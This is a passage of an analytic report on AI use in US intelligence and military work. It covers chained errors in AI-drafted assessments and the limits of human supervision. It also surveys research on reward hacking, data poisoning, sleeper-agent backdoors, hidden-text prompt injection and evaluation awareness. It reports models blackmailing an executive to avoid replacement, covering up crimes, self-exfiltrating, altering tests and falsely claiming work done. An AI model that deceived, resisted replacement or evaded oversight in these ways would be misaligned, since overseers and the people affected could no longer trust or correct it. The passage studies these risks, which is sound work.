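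He had reorganised the agency around this argument. The Directorate of Digital Innovation became the Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that the old directorate's offensive cyber work went to the Center for Cyber Intelligence. A new office gives companies a single point of contact. An "aggressive data sprint" is meant to standardise the CIA's data and connect its separate collections. AI tools need broad access to data to be useful, but that access also means a compromised tool or an intruder could reach more of it.

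Commercial suppliers will play a large part in this work. At the conference where Ratcliffe spoke, Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits for moving work to its cloud by October 2030. Ellis said in April that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and that it would spread its business among several. Using several suppliers protects the agency if one withdraws, but it also means the CIA has more models to test.

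In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, was still developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other purposes. In Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption*, an anonymous ODNI official also described a shared repository of authorisations, which could spare one agency from repeating another's security review. But if the first review misses something, every agency that relies on it will miss it too.

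Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow". Insurance Journal (2026), reporting on the speech, noted that guidelines on AI tools had not directly specified how much human involvement their use would require.

### How an error reaches a decision

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI issued in its present form in 2015, requires American analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence is separate and depends on how good the evidence is. For example, an analyst may judge an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one source whom nobody has met.

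A language model can produce text that looks like intelligence analysis without having weighed the evidence. It can write "likely" simply because reports of that type usually contain the word. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that intelligence is an especially hard case for generative AI, which does best with plenty of reliable data, because the information available on intelligence questions is incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory. A smooth paragraph can hide contradictions that should have lowered the analyst's confidence.

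In another invented case from the strait, the NSA intercepts a telephone call from the silent freighter. The mate tells the owner that the transponder is failing and that they "may have to" sail without it. One program transcribes the call and another translates it, but the translation reads "will sail without it". A language model summarises the owner's calls for the week and lists a plan to switch off the transponder. A drafting tool then combines the summary with the ship's earlier silences near an undersea cable and proposes the key judgement that the crew is likely preparing to damage the cable.

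This draft cites an intercept, uses an approved word for probability and mentions equipment failure as a less likely alternative. It would pass an automated check against the standards. An analyst with thirty more drafts to approve signs it, and the navy boards the ship. The best evidence for the innocent explanation was three words that the translation left out, and nobody could recover them without returning to the recording.

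Small error rates add up when AI handles several steps in a row. If transcription, translation, summary and drafting each preserved the meaning 98 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, roughly one report in thirteen would contain a mistake (1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8 per cent). Two agencies might also base reports on the same bad translation, and a model could then count those reports as two sources that confirm each other.

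All-human chains have failed in a similar way. Before the Iraq war of 2003, an informant codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans did not let American officers question him, and doubts about him did not reach everyone who relied on his reports. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council as fact. AI can worsen this weakness by adding more steps between a source and a reader, and by producing far more reports than anybody has time to trace back.

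AI might also help repair the chain. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* argues that the most valuable parts of an analyst's work, such as rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources, are left out of the finished document. With good AI tools, an analyst could record every step and give readers a searchable log instead of a summary. In the freighter's case, a link from the key judgement to the recording would have let a suspicious reader find the mistake in a minute. The proposal is promising, but it depends on somebody opening the log, and officials ask for summaries because they lack time to read more.

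Writers in the CIA's journal disagree about how much of the analyst's job should change. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) argues that the core of the job is "sensemaking", which includes forming hypotheses, choosing between competing interpretations and bringing dissent into the open. She also argues that AI cannot think, partly on the grounds that language models give that answer when asked. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of itself is generated text like any other. Her account of the job is more useful because it identifies work that does not appear in a finished report, so an agency could lose it without noticing.

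Two articles in the September 2026 issue raise opposing concerns. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realises it unless it changes radically to meet its customers' demands. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that software that rewards speed and easily read results can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the resulting damage to judgement rarely appears as an immediate error. Both may be right, since an official who can get an instant answer from a chatbot will not wait a week for a careful one, but an agency that competes on speed may give up the care that made its answers useful.

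### The double black box

Outsiders have several ways to check a defence programme. Much of the budget is public, losing bidders can challenge a contract, and a strike leaves damage that researchers can investigate, as Shabibi did in Somalia. Outsiders have few ways to check intelligence assessments. Agencies classify them to protect their sources, only a small number of people read them, and the US government publishes its total spending on intelligence but not what each agency spends on AI. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part in the model-testing programme. When hackers broke into an unclassified CIA and ODNI system in November 2026, an unnamed person familiar with the matter confirmed the breach, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*.

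Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, calls the use of AI in national security a "double black box" in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. One box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its developers cannot fully explain. The other is the secrecy around national security, which keeps most people from learning how agencies use the system. Each makes the other harder to examine, because the independent researchers best able to probe a model usually lack the clearance to see how an agency uses it, while a member of Congress with access to the secrets may lack the expertise to assess the model. Deeks worries that the public and its representatives then cannot tell whether the agencies use AI lawfully and competently.

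The agencies reply that oversight exists but has to happen in private. They have lawyers and inspectors general, and they answer to two congressional committees whose members can see classified material. GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* quotes Lakshmi Raman, then the CIA's chief AI officer, as saying that people decide "the level of oversight, the risk to take and even whether to continue".

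A recent case partly supports this reply. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products that fell short of its analytic standards and were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of reports written over the previous decade, and an internal review under Ellis agreed. So agencies can review and withdraw finished work. But some of the corrections may have come years too late for the officials who relied on the reports, and the president appoints the board that judged the reports' political independence.

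Reviewing machine-written reports will also take more preparation. An inspector can ask a human analyst why she trusted a source, but to review a report that a model drafted, the inspector needs the exact version of the model, its instructions and the documents it was given. An agency that replaces its software quickly will have these only if it saved them when the report was drafted.

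## Why might an agent act against its operators' intentions?

An agency that has saved a model, its instructions and its documents can reconstruct what it asked an agent to do, but may still be unable to tell which objective the agent was pursuing. Engineers train a neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, by adjusting as many as trillions of numbers until its outputs score well. They do not write rules for its behaviour, so they cannot find out what the finished system will do by reading its code.

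An agent can work against its operators because it became misaligned in training or because an adversary has compromised it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that defence and intelligence agencies should treat misalignment as a separate problem from ordinary unreliability, and that misalignment may be more likely in war. Nearly all the evidence for and against that argument comes from laboratory tests of commercial models.

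### How training can produce the wrong objective

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program earns a reward, usually a numerical score, when an attempt succeeds. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward. The score measures only what somebody managed to specify, so a program that finds an easier way to earn it than doing the intended task will learn that instead. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. In one experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on screen to be grasping it.

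An intelligence agency could train a model to act against its intentions without noticing. Suppose it trains a drafting model on analysts' ratings, and busy analysts give high marks to drafts with many citations and a confident tone. The model will learn to write that way, and the accuracy of its assessments will affect its score only when an analyst checks them.

A correct reward does not guarantee the right objective either. Researchers trained another agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the far right. The agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had pushed the agent towards the goal its developers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

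The navy in the strait could make the same mistake. If the hostile ship in its training exercises always switched off its transponder, an agent that had learned to treat silent ships as hostile would pass every exercise. In the real strait, it would competently track a freighter with a broken transponder but ignore a minelayer that was broadcasting its name.

The arm and the coin-seeking agent could not have hidden their failures, because they had no concept of a test or of what their developers wanted. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, including a good deal about tests, oversight and deception, so a model can detect signs that a prompt comes from an evaluation and respond to it differently. CNAS calls the worst version of this deceptive misalignment, in which a model's objective is wrong and its behaviour keeps people from finding out. This need not involve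 anything like human guile, because if developers can reward good behaviour only where they are looking, a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of being watched will score as well as one that always behaves well.

### How an opponent can change an agent's behaviour

One way to tamper with an agent is through its training data. Language models learn from text on the open web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment in which they added documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any size tested produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty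 times as much text as the smallest.

Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison. The experiment undermines that assumption for a crude attack on fairly small models. Gibberish output is also easy to notice. A foreign intelligence service would rather teach a model to misjudge one class of ship, and the experiment did not test whether 250 documents would be enough for that.

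Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, expect data poisoning and theft to become more likely as AI systems become more valuable. The industry leaders, officials and other experts they consulted ranked better control of what agents may do third among the field's most important needs, behind a national deterrence strategy and sharing information about incidents. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since some of its authors work for companies that sell this kind of protection.

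An opponent can also manipulate an agent after training, through the documents it reads. A language model receives its orders and these documents as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In the strait, a shipowner could add a line of white text on a white background to the company's website, stating that the navy has cleared all its vessels and that the inquiry should be closed. An agent that fetches the page to look up the freighter's history might then close the inquiry. The shipowner needs no access to the navy's network and only has to guess that an agent will visit the page. Developers train models to ignore such text, which makes the attack less likely to work but does not rule it out.

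A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Anthropic researchers built models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents, to test whether safety training would remove the backdoors. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors survived further safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. A navy that suspects a model has a backdoor therefore cannot count on retraining to remove it. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the result does not show how often real models contain them.

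A secret loyalty is broader than a backdoor because the model favours one party, such as a foreign government or a faction inside the company that built it, across many situations. There may be no single trigger phrase for testers to find. An agency creates more opportunities to plant a secret loyalty when it adapts a commercial model to its own needs. The Department of Defense's data has reportedly already been used for fine-tuning, an extra round of training for a special purpose, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). The memorandum is from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

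An operator who sees an agent copy files to an unknown server may not be able to tell whether training went wrong or an enemy interfered. Pistillo and colleagues would treat the agent as an insider risk in both cases, much as Shah and colleagues propose for misaligned systems. American definitions of insider risk include harm that employees cause unintentionally, so an agency could restrict and monitor a model without first working out what, if anything, it intends. But most existing rules apply only to people, which leaves AI models on classified networks outside programmes that would cover a clerk with the same access.

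### What the experiments found

In the best-known experiment on misalignment in agents, from June 2025, Anthropic's researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read employees' emails and send their own. In one scenario, the model found out that the company planned to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Across the scenarios, models from every major developer in the experiment were at least sometimes willing to do harm, such as by leaking secrets to a competitor.

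Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributes this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning". The researchers observed text in which a model weighed up the blackmail before attempting it. At the time, they knew of no comparable case outside the laboratory.

Critics called the scenarios contrived, and one blogger mocked the simulated company as "an extremely normal company". The emails gave the model a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left it few other options. The researchers accepted that real models would rarely meet such a combination. CNAS finds the criticism reasonable but replies that failure in a contrived scenario is still failure, and limits how much assurance a developer can offer about ordinary ones. Both points are valid. The 96 per cent figure does not estimate how often a fielded agent would act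 against its operators, but armed forces have less reason than companies to dismiss contrived scenarios, because an enemy who knows which combination of messages triggers such behaviour can deliberately create it.

Most of these tests examine whether an agent will betray a company that is pursuing legitimate interests. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) instead sets the company's interests against the law, and reports that agents covered up fraud and violent crime. A commander could use an agent this obedient to hide an unlawful strike. CNAS, by contrast, lists inappropriate whistleblowing as one form that misalignment could take in national security. Training a model never to report its operators would address that problem but could easily make the model more willing to cover up crimes.

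A later Anthropic experiment, from November 2025, examined where misalignment comes from. The researchers took a model that had read about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12 per cent of attempts. After standard safety training, the model behaved well on prompts like those used in that training but remained misaligned on others.

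The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating mostly did not spread to sabotage and deception. In CNAS's interpretation, the model had not learned to see cheating as breaking the rules, so it did not learn to break rules in general. Developers could then discourage the cheating itself with instructions when they deployed the model.

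These results rely on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere, which has become harder to assume. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 sent the threat in about 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in less than 7 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. On some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be under evaluation more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) confirms the trend across the industry and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

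Some of the evidence comes from more ordinary work. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations that resembled its real traffic and compared its answers with its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In some cases GPT-5 invented facts or claimed to have done things that its reasoning contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a coding task so that it seemed to have succeeded, even when its instructions forbade this. These failures are less dramatic than blackmail, but a false claim to have checked a source is much closer to what an intelligence analyst would encounter.

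### What the models of 2026 do

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are now old models. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, by Scheurer and Meinke, notes that recent system cards (the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests) report less frequent misbehaviour, but that total harm can still rise if a few severe failures cause most of it. Their team at Apollo estimated the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions, and the costliest 1 per cent of sessions accounted for 20 per cent of the total. Two statistical curves fit the data about equally well. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the worst one would typically cost about $10,000 on one curve and $760,000 on the other. A defence department that builds 100,000 agents will accumulate sessions quickly, and nobody yet knows which curve would describe the cost of the agents' mistakes.

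In 2026, agents from the leading AI companies left test environments and reached outside systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls these the first series of real-world loss-of-control incidents. Their cause is partly disputed. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from the letter. Even if a misconfigured test explains how an agent was able to get out, it does not explain why the agent did so.

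Tests have also become less informative. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as one named "Hacker-Opus". The lower rates of misbehaviour in system cards are therefore weaker evidence of alignment than they would be if the tests could detect a model known to be misaligned.

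### Does misalignment differ from unreliability?

Military systems failed long before they used neural networks. In 1991, a software timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. CNAS gives three reasons, some stronger than others, why misalignment is a different kind of problem from these failures.

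It argues first that greater capability improves an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one worse. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will become better at finding them. Similarly, the coin-seeking agent would only reach the wrong end of the course sooner if it ran faster. Commercial models have a more mixed record. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were much more capable than earlier models but showed pronounced reward hacking, and xAI's Grok 4 tended to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. Later releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable and misbehaved less. Greater capability therefore increases the damage a misaligned agent can do, but developers can make misbehaviour rarer at the same time.

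CNAS's next reason, that misalignment can be invisible during development, has the most evidence behind it. Sleeper agents passed their safety evaluations, and suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests changed its behaviour. Ordinary faults can also go unnoticed. The Patriot's timing error grew the longer the battery ran, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for about a hundred hours. But a clock drifts at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching, so engineers could have found the fault with a longer test. A longer test of a language model may just give it more signs that it is being tested.

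The claim that misaligned errors are more likely to compound has less support. CNAS argues that an unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, while a misaligned one keeps pursuing the wrong objective and may resist correction. Researchers have seen early forms of this, including models trying to copy themselves to other systems without permission. But many of the failures from more realistic settings, such as an invented citation or an altered test, were isolated acts. Ordinary errors can also compound. A translation program has no objective, but if it always drops "may have to", it will distort every report that uses its translations.

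These reasons justify testing for misalignment separately, mainly because an agent can score well on a reliability test and still be misaligned. They do not show that misalignment will cause more harm in military service than ordinary error, which has a much longer record of causing deaths.

CNAS worries most about two abilities, because a failure involving either might be irreversible. One is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there beyond its operators' reach. Whether it can do this depends on its hacking skills and internet access, and an agent built to break into foreign networks needs both. As recently as 2025, CNAS did not consider self-exfiltration a pressing concern, but it expects military and intelligence agencies to face it early because they are the most likely to deploy models with the strongest offensive cyber skills.

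The other ability is AI research. A misaligned model that helps to train its successor could pass on its own tendencies, plant a backdoor or overlook faults in an evaluation. Pistillo and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. No misaligned model is known to have corrupted its successor. But earlier models do a growing share of the work of building new ones, and a defence ministry that buys a new model cannot easily inspect that work.

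### Would war make misalignment likelier?

Misalignment tends to surface when conditions differ from those in training, and war often brings unexpected conditions, many of them created deliberately by the enemy. This is CNAS's best reason for expecting more misalignment in national security work. An opponent who discovered that the strait agent treats ships with their transponders off as hostile would keep its minelayers' transponders on. But the same conditions also make ordinary errors more common, so the argument supports caution about AI in war generally and does little to show how much of the trouble would come from misalignment.

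CNAS also suggests that fiction is one cause. There is some evidence that stories of misbehaving AI in the training data, such as Arthur C. Clarke's *Space Odyssey* novels with HAL 9000, make models more likely to misbehave. Stories in which a military AI turns on its operators are common, so a model that recognises a military setting might continue the familiar plot. CNAS says only that this may create a real risk, and the idea is still a guess. Researchers could test it at little expense by giving the same task in a military and a civilian setting to models trained with and without such stories.

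A harder problem is that developers have mostly trained commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while national security work requires exceptions to all three. An agent may have to withhold information from a user without the right clearance, deceive an enemy or support the use of force. It must do these things only when authorised, and the habit must not spread to its dealings with its own side. In the reward-hacking experiment, a narrow habit of cheating spread to sabotage, which suggests that this danger is real. The habit spread much less when the model's instructions had permitted the cheating. If that result carries over, an armed force might be able to train a model in deception safely by making the authorisation explicit. No published experiment appears to have tested this with military tasks.

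CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research on whether a military setting makes misaligned behaviour more or less likely. Apart from wargames, which test the advice that models give in a simulated crisis, almost nothing public measures misalignment in military use. For fielded systems there are mainly assurances, such as the Army cyber commander's remark that none of his agents had strayed. The lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety, because the systems are new, much of their work is secret, and a misaligned agent's error could be mistaken for an ordinary one. Pistillo and colleagues caution in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that misbehaviour in an adversarial laboratory test does not mean a model will behave that way once deployed. They still want agencies to prepare, since commercial models already run on the department's classified networks.

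### How large is the risk today?

The most careful public estimates concern the AI companies' own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By the following summer, the company rated this risk "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment the company knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. The report concedes that awareness of being tested may be more common among the models than the company believes.

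METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

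If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet cause a catastrophe, that safety will end as they improve, perhaps soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An earlier pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developers' permission.

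These judgements are about catastrophe, and mostly about what agents might do inside the companies. They do not cover smaller failures that could still start a fight in the strait. An agent far too weak to escape human control entirely could still send a patrol boat after the wrong ship.

Experts disagree most about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, thought most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, is far more pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the institute's view that if researchers use anything like today's methods to build AI that greatly surpasses people, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *The Problem* also quotes Geoffrey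 Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who has called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, and has elsewhere put the existential risk above 50 per cent. The large gap between his two estimates suggests that neither is based on much measurement.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, took the opposite view in 2024. He called the idea that AI would soon threaten humanity "complete B.S." and argued that language models could not really reason or plan. That argument has weakened now that agents plan and finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One can still accept that agents can plan but doubt that they will resist control. The laboratory results do not settle that question, because researchers built most of the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour.

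The incidents of 2026 increased concern within the industry. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, and that several researchers and company leaders called for slower development overall. Disagreement persists, Cotra explains, because there is no settled way to measure whether a more powerful system would try to undermine human control, and when a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can hardly tell whether training made it safer or taught it to pass.

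## Can people still supervise agents that work faster than they do?

Armed forces that cannot be sure an agent is aligned usually promise that a person will supervise it. Supervision gives humans control only if that person can actually understand, approve, correct and stop what the system does. An officer with the authority to refuse a strike may not have time to examine it, or may lack the information that would show it to be wrong.

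Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental", appearing to have control but having little effect on the decision. She adds that focusing on the final approval draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. In *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time, or approves a target without being able to follow the software's reasoning.

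### Too little time

Suppose a headquarters has twenty reviewers, each on an eight-hour shift, to check the targets that its software nominates. Together they have 9,600 minutes. If the software nominates 1,000 targets, each one gets 9.6 minutes, which is enough to open a recent satellite image and look for signs of civilians, such as a playground. If it nominates 10,000, each gets about 58 seconds, and a reviewer can do little more than read the software's label.

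Suppose that 5 per cent of the nominations are wrong. Among 1,000 targets there are 50 errors, and if the reviewers catch half of them, 25 pass. Among 10,000 there are 500 errors, and if the hurried reviewers catch only a fifth, 400 pass. The headquarters has ten times as many targets but sixteen times as many undetected errors. Hiring another 180 reviewers would restore the 9.6 minutes, but 250 errors would still pass. To get back to 25 undetected errors with the original staff, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

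The error and catch rates in the example are invented, because the officials who describe these programmes have not given real ones. The volume is less far-fetched, since American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the Maven Smart System reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A commander could use the time saved for more careful review, but the example shows what happens if the commander uses it all to strike more targets.

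### Automation bias

Reviewers with plenty of time can still trust a machine too much. This automation bias can lead them to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers presented the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They also randomly chose whether its advice would be right or wrong.

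Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They followed the human more often than the AI when the advisers had been extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when the advisers were still in training. The predicted chance of switching after the AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators more deferential than no introduction. These figures measure how often participants relied on the adviser, and doing so was sometimes the right choice.

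Soldiers may respond differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched 14 per cent of the time and the public 23 per cent. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often when it had been extensively tested as when it was still in training. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets did so less often.

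Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, which is close to chance. People who struggle to identify the aircraft have good reason to take advice. The cadets were also students taking a survey of about twelve minutes for a little course credit, whereas Bode notes that automation bias gets stronger under the pressure and stress typical of war.

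More accurate software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct nominations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

An analyst who no longer identifies ships herself, because software does it, will probably get worse at it and then depend on the software more. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who did badly in the practice rounds were more likely to switch their answers. Neither survey followed people over time, so they do not show how quickly this happens. An armed force could find out by regularly giving its reviewers cases without the software's answer.

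Real operators have made both kinds of mistake. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy missiles failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings, which made the error harder to stop. The operators' organisation had taught them to rely on the machine, so it would be unfair to blame the three deaths on a few careless individuals.

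The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Both crews needed a way to tell when the machine was right, because a rule to distrust it might have saved the airmen in 2003 but would not have saved the passengers in 1988.

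### Losing track of an agent

Patriot and Aegis mainly had to classify what their radars detected. An agent also plans, keeps a memory and works with other agents, so its operator has more to keep track of. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists six ways these abilities could undermine human control of military agents. The paper derives them from what agents can do and reports no experiments, so evidence for each has to come from elsewhere.

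| Failure | How it could look in the strait | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence: the agent reads an order differently from the person who gave it | "Keep the lane clear" leads the agent to drive off fishing boats | Demonstrated outside the military, for example with hidden text that changes how a model reads its task |
| Correction absorption: the agent accepts a correction but barely changes course | Told to leave the freighter alone, the agent agrees and keeps a drone nearby "to watch the lane" | Partly demonstrated: commercial models have broken explicit instructions, but this subtler pattern is conjecture for military agents |
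| Belief resistance: stored evidence outweighs the operator's correction | An officer reports that the transponder is broken, and the agent still rates the ship as hostile | Conjectured |
| Commitment irreversibility: small permitted steps add up to one that nobody can undo | A drone, a radio warning and a patrol boat together provoke the other navy | Conjectured for military agents, with a limited precedent in older automation |
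| State divergence: the operator's picture no longer matches what the agent is doing | The officer thinks the agent is searching, but it has begun an interception | Partial precedent in older automation, conjectured for military agents |
| Cascade severance: agents react to one another until none responds properly to people | One drone behaves oddly, the others treat it as compromised, and their reactions look odd in turn | Conjectured |

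State divergence is dangerous because it can make a sensible order useless. If the officer tells the agent to stop searching after it has begun to intercept the freighter, the agent can stop searching while the patrol boat continues towards the freighter. The officer needs to know what the agent is doing now. A summary from half an hour ago may be worse than none because it gives her false confidence.

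Agents can also reinforce one another's errors in a simpler way than Sahoo's cascade. Suppose one agent marks the freighter as "possibly hostile" on the navy's shared map. A second agent treats the mark as a report and sends a drone to follow the ship. The first agent then records that a drone is following it, which looks like further evidence of a threat. The officer sees two agents agreeing, although neither has any new information about the freighter.

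Sahoo illustrates the failures he describes with eight surveillance drones at a river crossing. Twenty-three minutes into the mission, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of the drones accept it. The commander orders all eight to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo divides the actual change in behaviour by the change the operator intended, which gives a ratio of 0.4. An overall score for human control, equal to the lowest of six such measures, falls from 0.92 to 0.58. At that level the drones may take only reversible actions. The commander then resets the assessments of the drone that only partly complied, and control is back to normal 22 minutes after the false data arrived.

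The scenario shows how a navy could treat control as getting better or worse during a mission, which is more useful than a label such as "in the loop", but Sahoo invented the numbers. His score also requires a person or software to measure, during the mission, how far an agent's reading of an order differs from what the commander meant. That is very close to the problem the score is supposed to solve. An air defence crew also could not wait ten minutes for a correction, as drones watching a river can.

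### Do language-model agents belong in lethal decisions?

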